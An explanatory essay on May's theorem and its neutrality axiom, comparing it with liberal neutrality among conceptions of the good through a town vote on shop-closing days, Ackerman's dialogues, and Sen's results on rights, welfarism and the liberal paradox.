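# Neutrality between options in May's theorem and neutrality among conceptions of the good

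## What does May's theorem say, and why does only majority rule pass?

May's theorem is a result in social choice theory, the formal study of how groups turn their members' votes into joint decisions. It covers the simplest case, a choice between two options. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, published in *Econometrica*, the American mathematician Kenneth May (1952) set out four conditions that one might want a voting rule to meet. He proved that only simple majority rule meets all four. Under this rule, the option with more votes wins, and equal numbers make a tie.

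One of the four conditions, neutrality, requires that a voting rule not favour an option because of its label. Liberal political philosophers use the same word for the principle that the state should not favour one conception of the good over another, where a conception of the good is a person's view, religious or secular, of what makes a life worth living. Here, "neutrality axiom" means May's condition and "liberal neutrality" means the principle about the state. Majority rule provably satisfies the neutrality axiom, but whether its decisions must therefore satisfy liberal neutrality depends on what exactly the axiom requires. The answer matters to minorities that lose vote after vote, and to the users of AI systems that developers train on the pooled preferences of many people.

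### Votes as numbers

The two options are x and y (May calls them "alternatives"). Voter i's vote, Dᵢ, is 1 if the voter prefers x, −1 if the voter prefers y, and 0 if the voter is indifferent. A profile, (D₁, …, Dₙ), lists everyone's votes. The group's result, D, is 1 if x wins, −1 if y wins, and 0 if they tie. A voting rule is a function f that assigns a result to each profile, D = f(D₁, …, Dₙ).

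A function can meet this definition without being a sensible voting rule. One such function lets voter 1 decide alone, and another makes y win whatever the votes are. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, mentions a rule that chooses x whenever an odd number of voters support x. If nobody may abstain, n voters can fill in their ballots in 2ⁿ ways, and each of these profiles can have any of three results, so there are 3 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules, as Manning (2025) points out in *A tour of social choice theory*. That makes 81 rules for two voters, 6,561 for three, and 3³², or about 1.85 quadrillion, for five.

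May started with all possible voting rules, set conditions, and looked at which rules met them, rather than designing one rule and then listing its merits.

### The four conditions

Hansen (2009) restates May's conditions in symbols in a set of slides that reuses May's title, *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*. May himself calls a rule that meets them "decisive", "egalitarian", "neutral" and "positive responsive".

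- Decisiveness (May's "decisive"): f gives exactly one result for every profile that can be made up of the votes 1, 0 and −1.
- Anonymity (May's "egalitarian"): the result does not change when voters exchange votes. For every reordering j of the voters, f(D₁, …, Dₙ) = f(Dⱼ₍₁₎, …, Dⱼ₍ₙ₎).
- The neutrality axiom (May's "neutral"): if every voter reverses their vote, the result reverses too. In symbols, f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).
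- Positive responsiveness (May's "positive responsive"): if x is winning or level with y, and one voter moves towards x while the others stay put, x becomes the outright winner. In symbols, if f(D₁, …, Dᵢ, …, Dₙ) is 0 or 1, and Dᵢ′ > Dᵢ, then f(D₁, …, Dᵢ′, …, Dₙ) = 1.

A decisive rule must produce exactly one result for every pattern of votes, though that result may be a tie. List, in *Social Choice Theory*, calls this condition universal domain and justifies it on the grounds that the rule has to cope with any amount of disagreement among the voters, including patterns of votes that nobody expected.

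Positive responsiveness is stronger than it looks. It requires that extra support never hurt an option, which is hardly controversial. But it also requires what Fey (2002), in *May’s Theorem with an Infinite Population*, calls the "fragility of ties", meaning that a single vote is enough to break a tie, whether the electorate has five voters or fifty million. Even a voter who moves only from opposing x to being indifferent, from −1 to 0, turns a tie into a win for x. The formal condition mentions only moves towards x, but the neutrality axiom extends the same requirement to y.

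### What the neutrality axiom checks

Manning's example has five voters and the profile (1, 1, −1, 1, −1). Three voters want x and two want y, so under simple majority rule the result is 1. If every vote is reversed, the profile becomes (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1). Now three voters want y and two want x, so the result is −1. The result changes sign when all the votes do, as the neutrality axiom requires.

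The neutrality axiom compares a rule's result for one profile with its result for the profile in which every vote is reversed. No voter has to change their mind. With two options, reversing every vote is the same as swapping the labels x and y on the ballot papers, which is why authors often summarize the axiom as the requirement that the names of the options not matter.

Here are four rules on the same pair of profiles:

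| Rule | Result for (1, 1, −1, 1, −1) | Result for (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1) | Meets the neutrality axiom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 (x wins) | −1 (y wins) | Yes |
| x needs two thirds, otherwise y | −1 (y wins) | −1 (y wins) | No |
| Voter 1 decides alone | 1 (x wins) | −1 (y wins) | Yes |
| The option with fewer votes wins | −1 (y wins) | 1 (x wins) | Yes |

A dictatorship satisfies neutrality, because when everyone reverses their vote, the dictator does too, and the outcome reverses. So does the perverse rule that always gives victory to the smaller side. Neutrality alone is therefore a modest requirement, and it singles out majority rule only when combined with May's other conditions. The test is also the same whatever the options are, whether x is a new roof for the village hall or an established church.

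### The proof

The proof, given here in Hansen's order, shows that any rule f that meets all four conditions must be simple majority rule. In the proof, N(1), N(0) and N(−1) are the numbers of voters who cast each kind of vote.

First, anonymity implies that two profiles with the same three counts must have the same result, because they differ only in who cast which vote, and exchanging votes among the voters turns one profile into the other. The rest of the argument therefore needs only the counts, such as "three for x, two for y", and not the voters' names.

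Next, suppose that the two options have equal support, N(1) = N(−1), and that x wins. If we reverse every vote, y must win by neutrality. But the reversal only swaps two equal numbers, so the counts stay the same, and by anonymity x must still win. A decisive rule cannot give both results for the same profile, so x cannot win. By the same argument, y cannot win either. The result must therefore be a tie, which satisfies neutrality because 0 is its own negative.

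Now suppose x is ahead by a single vote. If one of its supporters abstained instead, support would be equal and the result would be a tie, as just shown. Restoring that person's vote moves one voter towards x from a tie, so x wins outright by positive responsiveness.

A lead of two reduces to a lead of one in the same way. If one supporter of x abstains, x leads by one and wins. If that supporter then votes for x again, x still wins, because positive responsiveness applies to an option that is already ahead as well as to one that is tied. A lead of three reduces to a lead of two, and so on for a lead of any size, by induction from the tie.

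That leaves the profiles in which y leads. If we reverse every vote in such a profile, x leads by the same margin and therefore wins. The neutrality axiom then implies that y wins in the original profile. So the rule gives the same result as simple majority voting in every profile.

Checking that majority rule meets the conditions is quicker. Counting always yields one of the three results. Exchanging votes between voters doesn't change the counts. Reversing all votes swaps N(1) with N(−1), so any lead passes to the other option. And when one voter moves towards x, the difference N(1) − N(−1) rises, so a difference of zero or more becomes positive.

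One step of the proof has a voter abstain (vote 0), which some bodies do not allow. Without abstentions, an odd number of voters cannot split evenly, so the proof has no evenly split profile to start from. The theorem still holds, by an argument that Holliday and Pacuit (2023) sketch in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*. Take the five voters again, with x ahead by three to two, and suppose that y wins or ties anyway. By anonymity and the neutrality axiom, x must then win or tie whenever y is ahead by three to two. Now let one supporter of x switch to y. Since y was already winning or tied and has gained a vote, y must win outright. But y is now ahead by three to two, so x must win or tie, which contradicts y's outright win.

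With five voters and no abstentions, we can count how many rules each condition removes. The figure of 1.85 quadrillion rules already assumes decisiveness. Under anonymity, the result can depend only on how many votes x receives, from zero to five. Each of these six totals has three possible results, which leaves 3⁶ = 729 rules. Under neutrality, the result for five votes determines the result for none, four determines one, and three determines two, so only three results can be chosen freely and 27 rules remain. Positive responsiveness removes 26 of them, leaving only majority rule.

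The argument assumes a finite number of voters because it compares counts. Fey shows what happens with infinitely many voters, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose every third voter wants y and the rest want x. Mathematically, the two infinite groups are the same size, and rearranging the voters can swap them. Anonymity and the neutrality axiom then force a tie, although x seems to have two thirds of the vote.

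### A rule for each missing condition

May's title describes the four conditions as "independent", which means that none of them follows from the other three. Proving this for a condition requires a rule that breaks it but meets the other three, and Hansen gives an example for each.

Without anonymity, a rule can give voter 1 two votes and everyone else one. In the profile (1, 1, −1, 1, −1), x then wins by four votes to two. If voters 1 and 3 swap ballots, three people still support x and two support y, but voter 1's two votes now go to y, and the result is a tie at three votes each.

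Without the neutrality axiom, a two-thirds quota becomes possible. Let x be a change in the law and y the default, meaning what happens if no decision is made. In Hansen's version x wins if it has more than twice as many votes as y; exactly twice as many give a tie, and with fewer y wins. As the table showed, three votes out of five are not enough for x, while three out of five are plenty for y. All voters have the same weight under this rule, and each extra vote for x counts in its favour. Only the even treatment of the options has gone. (Whether such quota rules protect minorities or merely protect the default is a separate matter.)

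The rule "unanimity or else a tie" treats all voters alike and both options alike, but it breaks positive responsiveness. With five voters, x wins if all five want x, y wins if all five want y, and any other profile is a tie, so the rule almost never picks a winner. If x leads three to two, the result is a tie, and it remains a tie when a fourth voter switches to x.

The example for decisiveness is more of a technicality. It is simple majority rule, except that the group adopts both options when support is equal. With two votes on each side and one abstention, this rule gives both 1 and −1 as results.

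### A characterisation is not yet a justification

List classes May's result as an early characterisation theorem. A theorem of this kind identifies conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for one particular rule, or for one class of rules. The four conditions taken together are thus logically equivalent to simple majority rule in a choice between two options. (With three or more options other rules can pass as well, which is a different problem.)

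Anyone who accepts all four conditions for a decision has to accept majority rule for it. But someone convinced that majority rule is wrong for that decision can use the same theorem to conclude that at least one of the conditions is wrong there. May's summary, which Hansen reproduces, is that any other rule will in some situation lack a definite result, favour one individual, favour one alternative, or "fail to respond positively to individual preferences". Mathematics cannot settle whether these are faults in a given case.

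List gives the example of a criminal jury. If conviction requires a supermajority and acquittal is the default, the rule deliberately violates the neutrality axiom, because a presumption of innocence favours one of the two options. A lawyer can defend the practice without finding a mistake in May's proof, by denying that the rule should treat guilt and innocence equally.

Anonymity requires more than the ordinary idea that voters are equal, although it looks like the safest of May's four conditions. Bartholdi, Hann‐Caruthers and colleagues (2021) observe that many procedures give all voters identical roles and still violate it. Suppose nine voters are divided into three districts of three, each district votes by majority, and the majority of districts decides. No voter has a better position than any other. But two votes in each of two districts are enough to win, so four voters can defeat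 the other five, and the result may change if voters in different districts exchange votes, which anonymity forbids. When Bartholdi and colleagues replace anonymity with a weaker condition that still treats voters equally, a much wider range of rules passes. Under some of these rules, a winning coalition can be a vanishing share of the population, though never smaller than the population's square root, which is a thousand people in a population of a million. Anyone who wants to derive majority rule from the equality of voters therefore has to argue for May's stronger condition.

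Positive responsiveness has the least obvious defence. Suppose we keep the uncontroversial part, that extra support never hurts an option, and drop the requirement that one extra vote always breaks a tie. Grossi states that majority rule then passes alongside every rule under which either option needs the same fixed number of votes, larger than half, to win, and the result is otherwise a tie. With five voters and no abstentions, four of the 27 rules pass, with thresholds of three, four, five and six votes. The threshold of three is majority rule, and the threshold of six is a degenerate case in which the result is always a tie. Only the requirement that a single vote can always break a tie excludes the other three. One may well doubt that requirement, since in a large electorate a one-vote lead can depend on who was ill that day. The best reply is probably that ties have consequences too.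 When a group fails to decide, whatever was happening before usually continues, so a rule that produces many ties will in practice favour the status quo.

Introducing his own list of conditions, Grossi writes that "no axiom can really be considered unquestionable". Rejecting an axiom does not always mean rejecting majority rule, however, because other arguments support it. Dasgupta and Maskin's *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* offers a characterisation meant as an alternative to May's. It replaces positive responsiveness with conditions that include the Pareto property, under which an option cannot win if everybody prefers another one. Majority rule satisfies their conditions over a wider range of possible voter preferences than essentially any other rule. List also presents two arguments based on outcomes, one about the group's likelihood of getting a factual question right and the other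 about voters' satisfaction with the result.

Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions, like May's, include anonymity and the neutrality axiom. A good objection to the neutrality axiom therefore counts against both characterisations. The axiom has to be defended on the ground that, in the decision at hand, nobody has a good reason for a presumption in favour of x or y before the votes are in.

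## What is neutrality among conceptions of the good, and does majority rule provide it?

Charles Larmore, an American philosopher and one of the main defenders of liberal neutrality, starts from the fact that reasonable people keep disagreeing about how to live, however carefully they think. According to Young (2002) in *Illusions of Difference?*, Larmore holds that this disagreement was first about religion and widened over four centuries to the good life in general.

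A citizen can accept the principle without doubting her own convictions. She can be certain that her neighbour is wasting his life and still deny that the state may act on her opinion. The principle also has limits. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out in a 1983 essay for The New York Review of Books that liberals who are neutral about the good life cannot also be neutral about justice, since liberalism is itself a controversial theory of justice. *Liberalism and Capabilities* (Lehning 1990) reports that the liberal philosopher John Rawls extended equal opportunity only to "permissible" conceptions of the good, meaning those that respect his principles of justice, so someone whose idea of a good life includes persecuting heretics cannot complain that the state is taking sides.

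Philosophers disagree about what it would mean for a state not to favour a conception of the good, and the same law can be neutral under one definition but not under another.

### One town, two votes

Imagine a town of 100 people. For religious reasons, 60 of them rest on Sunday and 40 on Saturday. The town first votes on whether all shops must close on Sunday or on Saturday. Each person votes for their own day, and Sunday wins by 60 to 40.

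Later the town votes again, between "everyone closes Sunday" and "each shop chooses its day". The Sunday-keepers like having the whole town quiet on the same day, and they don't want to lose customers to shops that open while they are at church. All 60 vote for Sunday closing, and it wins 60 to 40 again.

Under the Sunday law, a shopkeeper whose Sabbath is Saturday closes that day for religious reasons and on Sunday because the law requires it, so she trades five days a week. A competitor whose Sabbath is Sunday trades six. If each shopkeeper could choose which day to close, both would trade six.

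Majority rule satisfies the neutrality axiom in both votes, because reversing all 100 ballots would reverse the result. Whether the town has respected liberal neutrality depends on which version of liberal neutrality is meant.

### Procedure and aim

Three of the versions appear in Rawls's later work, including *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988). The first is neutrality of procedure. A way of reaching decisions is neutral in this sense if one can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. Counting hands in the town hall is a good candidate, since nobody has to believe that Sunday is holy to accept the count. Both votes meet this standard, and so would any other vote the town conducted in the same way. Rawls did not claim this kind of neutrality for his own theory, whose principles of justice have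 moral content.

Rawls and Larmore defend neutrality of aim. In *Liberalism and the Neutrality of the State*, a chapter of his 1987 book *Patterns of Moral Complexity*, Larmore argues that the state should not promote a conception of the good "because of its presumed intrinsic superiority" (quoted in Lehning). In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) splits this idea into two. A law violates neutrality of aim if its purpose is to make some conception of the good more successful or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification if the fundamental reason for it includes a judgement about the value of a conception of the good.

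On either reading, the vote count doesn't show whether the Sunday law is neutral. If the 60 want to draw their neighbours into church, it is not neutral. If they want shop workers to have a day off with their families, and choose Sunday because it already suits most people, it is neutral, although its text and its effect on the Saturday-keepers are the same. Real voters would have mixed motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives this as a reason why some philosophers judge officials' public justifications rather than their private aims.

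Patten thinks that both readings permit too much. Suppose legislators who have no opinion about whether the majority's religion is true give it official status because they expect this to increase the state's authority. Their aim and their justification are both civic, yet an established church is a clear case of favouritism. The encyclopedia describes a stricter version of neutrality of justification, which also forbids the state to promote one conception of the good as a means to a neutral end. This version would rule out the established church, but it might not rule out the Sunday law, because giving workers a common day off doesn't depend on anyone becoming more devout.

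Lehning, following the philosopher Peter de Marneffe, distinguishes legislative neutrality, which requires a neutral reason for every law, from constitutional neutrality, which requires one only for the system of laws as a whole. Larmore applies his principle mainly to constitutional matters, meaning the basic rights and duties of citizens. A defender of the Sunday law could therefore say that opening hours are too minor for the principle to apply. This argument is less convincing when the law makes it harder to practise a religion.

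### Effect and treatment

Neutrality of effect concerns how a law affects the various conceptions of the good. In Patten's formulation, a policy violates it by making one conception more or less successful, relative to some appropriate baseline, unless other policies offset the difference. Success can mean having more adherents or being easier for adherents to follow.

If the baseline is a town with no closing law, the Sunday law fails, because the Saturday-keepers lose a day's trade each week. "Each shop chooses" passes, since both groups carry on as before. But if the baseline is a town that has closed on Sundays for a century, free choice is the policy that changes the two groups' relative position. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who rejected the ideal of neutrality altogether, described an even more demanding standard, under which a neutral state must give people an equal prospect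 of realizing whatever conception of the good they choose. Free choice fails that standard if Saturday happens to be the busiest shopping day.

Few liberals accept neutrality of effect, and for good reason. Patten notes that even basic liberties have unequal effects, because dull or unpopular ways of life lose followers once people are free to leave them. Young reports that Larmore also gives up neutrality of effect as unattainable.

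Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, applies to the policy itself rather than to the intention behind it or its effects. The state violates it when its policies accommodate some conceptions of the good more than others. His example is a public field that any group may book for the team sport of its choice. If many people in the area play softball and only a handful play cricket, the cricketers may never have enough players for a game. The effects are very unequal, but the policy offers both groups the same thing on the same terms. A state that taxed one group's equipment at 15 per cent and the other's at 25 per cent would treat them unequally, even if the difference deterred nobody from playing.

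Both options in the town's first vote fail this standard, since each accommodates only one group's day of rest. In the second vote, "each shop chooses" passes and "everyone closes Sunday" fails.

A Sunday-keeper might object that the Sunday law treats people equally, because it applies to every shop and anyone can avoid the double closing by resting on Sunday. Patten answers the same objection about a special tax on lacrosse, which applies to an activity rather than to named persons and which players could avoid by taking up something else. He argues that the tax is still unfair, because people have an interest in pursuing the conception of the good they actually hold, and the tax makes this harder for one group for no reason connected with justice. He calls this interest self-determination and thinks it weighs most heavily for commitments such as religion, which people often feel they cannot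 give up without betraying an obligation.

| Version | Everyone closes Sunday | Everyone closes Saturday | Each shop chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Passes if the vote was fair | Passes if the vote was fair | Passes if the vote was fair |
| Aim or justification | Depends on the reasons | Depends on the reasons | Depends on the reasons |
| Effect | Fails, if the baseline is no closing law | Fails, if the baseline is no closing law | Passes or fails, depending on the baseline |
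| Treatment | Fails | Fails | Passes |

One serious objection to the last column is that some Sunday-keepers may value a day on which the whole town stops, which no arrangement of individual choices will give them. Dworkin concedes that some ways of life need the backing of law and would be very difficult to live in a liberal society. Patten would reply that the state owes people equal accommodation, not equal success. He admits that this depends on a wider view of justice, in which fairness concerns the resources and opportunities people receive rather than how well their lives then go. He also treats neutrality of treatment as a weighty reason that other considerations can override. If the town had a compelling need to close all at once, the Sunday law might be justified, but it would still be somewhat unfair to the Saturday-keepers. Giving workers a weekly day off is not such a need, since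 a law that made every shop close one day a week but let each choose the day would do as well.

### Raz's objection

Raz was a perfectionist. Perfectionists believe that the state has a duty to promote the good of its subjects, as Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz objected that valuable ways of life often need public support and that strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture". He also argued from autonomy, a value that liberals share. People can direct their own lives only if they have an adequate range of worthwhile lives to choose from, and the state may sometimes have to maintain that range.

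Patten replies that modern societies already contain thousands of pursuits, far more than autonomy requires. Where people lack good choices, the usual cause is poverty or discrimination, and a state can remove those without ranking conceptions of the good. He also argues from fairness. If the state subsidizes a better way of life, some people will take it up and benefit, but the rest will have to pay for the policy while their own way of life loses followers and becomes harder to sustain. Patten does not rule out perfectionism entirely. He accepts that a small subsidy might be justified if it saved opera from vanishing, because each taxpayer would pay little.

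The dispute matters less for the town than it might seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restricted principle that Steven Wall, who is sympathetic to perfectionism, formulated in 2010. Under this principle, if reason cannot rank two ideals of the good and both have followers in a society, a state that promotes the good should support them even-handedly. Resting on Saturday and resting on Sunday look like two such ideals, so a perfectionist who accepts Wall's principle also has a reason to object to the Sunday law.

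### Why the axiom cannot tell the two votes apart

If x stands for "everyone closes Sunday" in both votes and y stands for the other option, the profile is the same both times, with sixty votes of 1 and forty of −1. A voting rule in May's sense depends only on the profile, so it must give the same result in both votes. Under majority rule that result is 1, which means x wins.

This is true of every rule in May's framework. A rule under which x needs two thirds of the votes, for example, is no better than majority rule at selecting the law that treats the groups alike, because the ballots don't show which law does. In the second vote it selects "each shop chooses", which looks like a gain for liberal neutrality, but in the first it closes every shop on Saturday, although only 40 people out of 100 want that.

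The neutrality axiom also involves a different comparison from the one liberals care about. In the second vote, it guarantees only that if 60 people had wanted free choice and 40 had wanted Sunday closing, free choice would have won. Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, puts the same idea in terms of thresholds, saying that a procedure favours an option if that option needs fewer votes to pass than the others do. In the town, every option needs 51 votes if nobody abstains, so majority rule favours none of them. Liberal neutrality, at least in the treatment version, compares how the winning law treats Saturday-keepers and Sunday-keepers, which a list of results for possible profiles doesn't show.

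The two comparisons are easy to confuse because they nearly coincide in the first vote. Each option there would impose one group's day of rest on the other, so treating the options equally also means treating the two days equally. The Saturday-keepers lose, but their day needed no more votes to win than Sunday did. In the second vote, the alternative to a Sunday law is a law that imposes nobody's day, so neither option would burden the Sunday-keepers in return. Majority rule now gives equal treatment to a law that favours one group and a law that favours neither.

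The profile also omits the voters' reasons. A vote cast out of piety and a vote cast for the sake of the shop workers both appear as 1. Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification depend on those reasons, so the neutrality axiom cannot guarantee either of them.

Majority rule can still produce a law that satisfies liberal neutrality. If 11 of the 60 Sunday-keepers came to prefer free choice, it would win by 51 to 49. The law's neutrality would then be due to those 11 voters rather than to majority rule.

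### Ackerman's case for a link

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman thought that May's theorem could do more for liberals than this. In *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980), he builds a theory of justice out of imaginary dialogues in which anyone who holds power must justify it to anyone who asks. A justification fails if it requires the power holder to claim that their conception of the good is better than a fellow citizen's, or that they are intrinsically superior to a fellow citizen.

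When he turns to voting, Ackerman uses May's theorem and holds that majority rule respects liberal neutrality because it declares no view better than another. One can see the appeal by putting May's conditions through Ackerman's test. If the votes of some citizens counted double, the others could ask why, and it is hard to think of an answer that doesn't make the favoured citizens superior. That supports anonymity. If one option had a head start, its opponents could ask why, and the answer would probably be that the view behind it is better. That supports the neutrality axiom. Under majority rule, the winners can simply say that more people voted their way, which insults nobody. (Ackerman concedes that a suitable lottery would pass too, so the argument does not single out majority rule.)

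This connects the two ideas by more than a shared word. But the connection concerns the reasons for adopting a voting rule, and a law also needs reasons of its own. If a majority vote were enough to justify a law, a town could establish a church by 60 votes to 40 and the result would count as neutral.

Ackerman does not accept that conclusion, because he limits the argument in two ways. First, it applies only to good-faith disagreement, in which citizens share liberal principles but differ over how best to carry them out. Suppose the whole town agrees that shop workers need a weekly day off, and the only question is whether inspectors or fines would enforce it better. Neither side claims that its way of life is superior or has a reason to expect an advantage, so majority rule seems right here.

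Second, Ackerman excludes exploitative options. Suppose the 60 propose a tax on Saturday-keeping shops to pay for repairs to Sunday-keeping ones. They cannot justify it to the people who would pay without claiming to matter more than they do, so Ackerman's principles keep it off the ballot. Treating the proposal and its rejection as equally eligible would already concede something to the exploiters. May's theorem applies to any two options, including exploitative ones.

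With both limits in place, citizens choose by majority rule only among options they could defend without claiming superiority. The results would respect liberal neutrality fairly well, but mainly because Ackerman's principles had removed the non-neutral options before anyone voted.

### Who decides which options are exploitative?

The tax on Saturday-keeping shops is an easy case, but the Sunday law is harder. A Sunday-keeper can say in good faith that a common day of rest benefits everyone and that Sunday inconveniences the fewest people. A Saturday-keeper can reply that she loses a day's trade each week so that others can enjoy their quiet. On Ackerman's terms, the second vote cannot go ahead until someone decides whether the Sunday law is a permissible way to arrange a day off or exploits the minority.

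If the town decides by majority vote, the same 60 people may well find their own proposal fair, and then the filter protects no one the original vote would have harmed. If a judge or a committee decides, a few people's judgement overrides everyone else's, and the losers can ask what justifies that arrangement. The town can't rely on everyone agreeing either, since it needed a procedure because its people disagree.

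Ackerman uses imaginary dialogues to sort acceptable justifications from unacceptable ones, but his critics doubted that this method works impartially. *Ideology and Truth-Seeking in Liberal Theory* (1984) accuses him of manipulating the dialogues so that principles other than his own cannot pass. Dworkin gives an example. One of Ackerman's characters, Manic, has built an equal share of resources into a fortune and wants to leave it to his child. A poorer child asks why she should not have the equal start that Manic had, and Manic falls silent. Dworkin says Manic could have claimed a right to dispose of what he had fairly earned, which does not make him superior to anyone. That claim may be wrong, but showing this requires an argument about justice, because the ban on claims of superiority does not rule it out.

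The Sunday law raises the same difficulty. Whether it is fair to make Saturday-keepers bear the burden of a common day of rest is a question of justice, on which liberals cannot be neutral. An honest defender of the law makes no claim of superiority, so Ackerman's test does not exclude the law. Ruling it out requires a positive principle, such as Patten's requirement of equal accommodation, and some of the 60 will reject that principle.

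Dworkin makes another point that counts against Ackerman here, though he directs it at Ackerman's case for economic equality. A principle that only forbids certain arguments cannot supply a positive argument for anything. If nobody may claim that their view is better, it does not follow that the larger group should get its way. That conclusion also requires the premise that citizens are equals, each entitled to an equal say. The premise is plausible, but it appeals to political equality, which liberal neutrality alone does not provide.

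Ackerman's defenders can fairly reply to the question of who decides that every theory of justice needs fallible people to apply it, and that a theory is not false because a judge might misapply it. Many cases are also clear enough that honest people would agree. This reply answers the objection to Ackerman's principles, but it also means that the Saturday-keepers are protected by those principles and the people who enforce them, not by May's conditions. The town could write the protection down in advance, as every shopkeeper's right to choose a day of rest. "Each shop chooses" would then prevail over "everyone closes Sunday" however people voted, and the town would no longer treat its two options alike.

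## Do individual rights conflict with the neutrality axiom?

The shopkeeper's right reflects a more general idea that some choices belong to one person, whatever everyone else prefers. The economist Amartya Sen gave two everyday examples in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most of the community would prefer white. Society should also let you decide whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if the majority has a preference about it. Majority rule protects neither choice, and Sen notes that people commonly call it illiberal for this reason.

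If your vote alone decides the colour of your walls, the rule "voter 1 decides alone" applies to that one question. Like any dictatorship, this rule satisfies the neutrality axiom but violates anonymity, because if you swapped ballots with a neighbour who prefers white, your walls would turn white.

A right can also guarantee a result, as the town's free choice of closing day does, and such a right violates the neutrality axiom. But we could describe the same right as a separate question for each shopkeeper, "Sunday or Saturday?", which she alone answers. Letting her decide satisfies the axiom, so a right over a single question about one person need not conflict with it. The conflict appears when a group must settle many questions by the same rule.

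### One rule for every pair

The neutrality axiom extends naturally to a group that compares many options, two at a time. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) describes it as requiring that a rule's results depend only on the votes for and against the options, not on the nature of the options. He calls "neutrality" a "somewhat flattering name" for what is only a restriction on information.

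The argument needs two conditions. Independence requires the result for a pair to depend only on how people vote on that pair. The extended neutrality axiom requires the rule to treat all pairs alike, so if each person votes on z and w exactly as they vote on x and y, then z must do as well against w as x does against y.

Suppose Ann has a right over x and y, so that x beats y whenever she prefers x to y, whatever the others want. Take any other pair, z and w, and suppose that Ann prefers z to w while the others vote in any way. Now suppose there is a profile in which every person votes on x and y just as they voted on z and w. Ann prefers x to y in that profile, so x beats y by her right. Since the votes on the two pairs match person by person, z must beat w by neutrality. The same argument works for any pair, so Ann decides every pair.

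If Bob also has a right over a single pair, then by the same reasoning he decides every pair. If he and the first rights-holder disagree about any pair, each one's preferred option must beat the other's, which is impossible. So at most one person can have a right under these conditions, and that person is a dictator.

If x and y differ only in the colour of Ann's walls, and z and w only in the colour of Bob's, a neutral rule that lets Ann choose between x and y must also let her choose between z and w, because it cannot depend on whose walls are at stake. Majority rule avoids this problem by letting the others override both Ann and Bob, even on the colour of their own walls.

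A group can divide its decisions beforehand, voting on the roads and leaving wall colours to the people who live with them. Most societies do something like this, but it means giving up the extended neutrality axiom, because the division depends on what the options concern.

### Utilities instead of votes

A vote contains little information. Ann presumably cares more about her own walls than Bob does, and a rule that took this into account might protect her without any special provision for rights. So suppose the group knows everyone's utility under each option and can compare utilities between people. A person's utility is a number for how well off they would be.

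Strong neutrality requires the group to rank options by people's utilities alone, which amounts to welfarism. Three other conditions together imply strong neutrality when there are at least three options. The rule must produce a consistent ranking for every possible set of utilities. Its ranking of two options must depend only on the utilities that those two options give. And the group must be indifferent between two options if every person is equally well off under both (Pareto indifference). Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, credits this result to a 1977 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers and to work by Sen from the same year.

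A small example shows why. Suppose x gives Ann 5 and Bob 2, while y gives Ann 3 and Bob 6. In some other profile z gives Ann 5 and Bob 2, and w gives them 3 and 6. Construct a third profile in which x and z both give 5 and 2, and y and w both give 3 and 6. By Pareto indifference the group is indifferent between x and z, and between y and w, so it must rank x against y as it ranks z against w. By independence, the ranking of x and y is the same as in the first profile, and the ranking of z and w the same as in the other one. The rankings in the two original profiles therefore agree, although the options may have nothing in common except the numbers. (When the two pairs share an option, the proof takes a detour through a third one.)

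Let x be a tax on Bob that pays for something Ann needs, and y no tax. Let z be a law that allows Ann to read Bob's private letters, and w a law that forbids it. With the same numbers as above, a welfarist must favor both the tax and the law allowing Ann to read the letters, or neither. Bob's distress at the intrusion makes no difference, because his loss of four units already includes it. Anyone who thinks the tax may be acceptable but reading the letters isn't must appeal to something other than utility, such as the fact that the letters are Bob's.

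Sen favours comparing people's well-being for other purposes, such as judging poverty and inequality, but he denies that such comparisons can settle a conflict over personal liberty. In his view, people have a claim over a choice in their private lives because the choice is personal, regardless of who feels more strongly about it. Ann would keep her claim over her walls even if a neighbour came to care about them more than she did.

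### Two readers and one book

Rights can also conflict with the seemingly harmless Pareto principle, which says that if everybody prefers one option to another, the group should not choose the one they like less. Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can satisfy this principle for all possible preferences and also let at least two people each decide the group's choice between one pair of options. Economists call this the liberal paradox.

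Sen illustrated it with D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. *Between Liberalism and Democracy* (Samet and Schmeidler, 1998) gives a version with two people and four outcomes. Ann wants to read the book, but for the sake of Bob's education she wants even more for him to read it. Bob thinks the book is salacious and would rather not read it, but he cares even more about keeping Ann from reading it.

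| Rank | Ann's preferences | Bob's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both read | Neither reads |
| Second | Only Bob reads | Only Bob reads |
| Third | Only Ann reads | Only Ann reads |
| Worst | Neither reads | Both read |

If Ann and Bob each have the right to decide whether to read the book, Ann's right excludes "neither reads", because she prefers "only Ann reads" and the two outcomes differ only in what she does. Her right also excludes "only Bob reads", because she prefers "both read". Bob's right excludes "both read", because he prefers "only Ann reads". That leaves "only Ann reads", which the Pareto principle excludes because both of them prefer "only Bob reads". The group therefore has no outcome left to choose.

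The two rights are consistent with each other, since together they select "only Ann reads". The Pareto principle is also consistent on its own, since it removes only that outcome and leaves three. The contradiction arises when rights that let each reader's preference settle their own reading are combined with a Pareto principle that lets a shared preference settle anything. The argument doesn't use the extended neutrality axiom. Still, the Pareto principle also ignores, to some extent, what preferences are about, since it treats Bob's preference about Ann's reading the same as his preference about his own.

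Caring about what others read isn't enough to produce the paradox. Samet and Schmeidler show that if people care about their own reading first, letting each person decide what to read never leads to an outcome that everyone would exchange for another. The paradox arises for Ann and Bob because each cares more about what the other reads than about their own reading.

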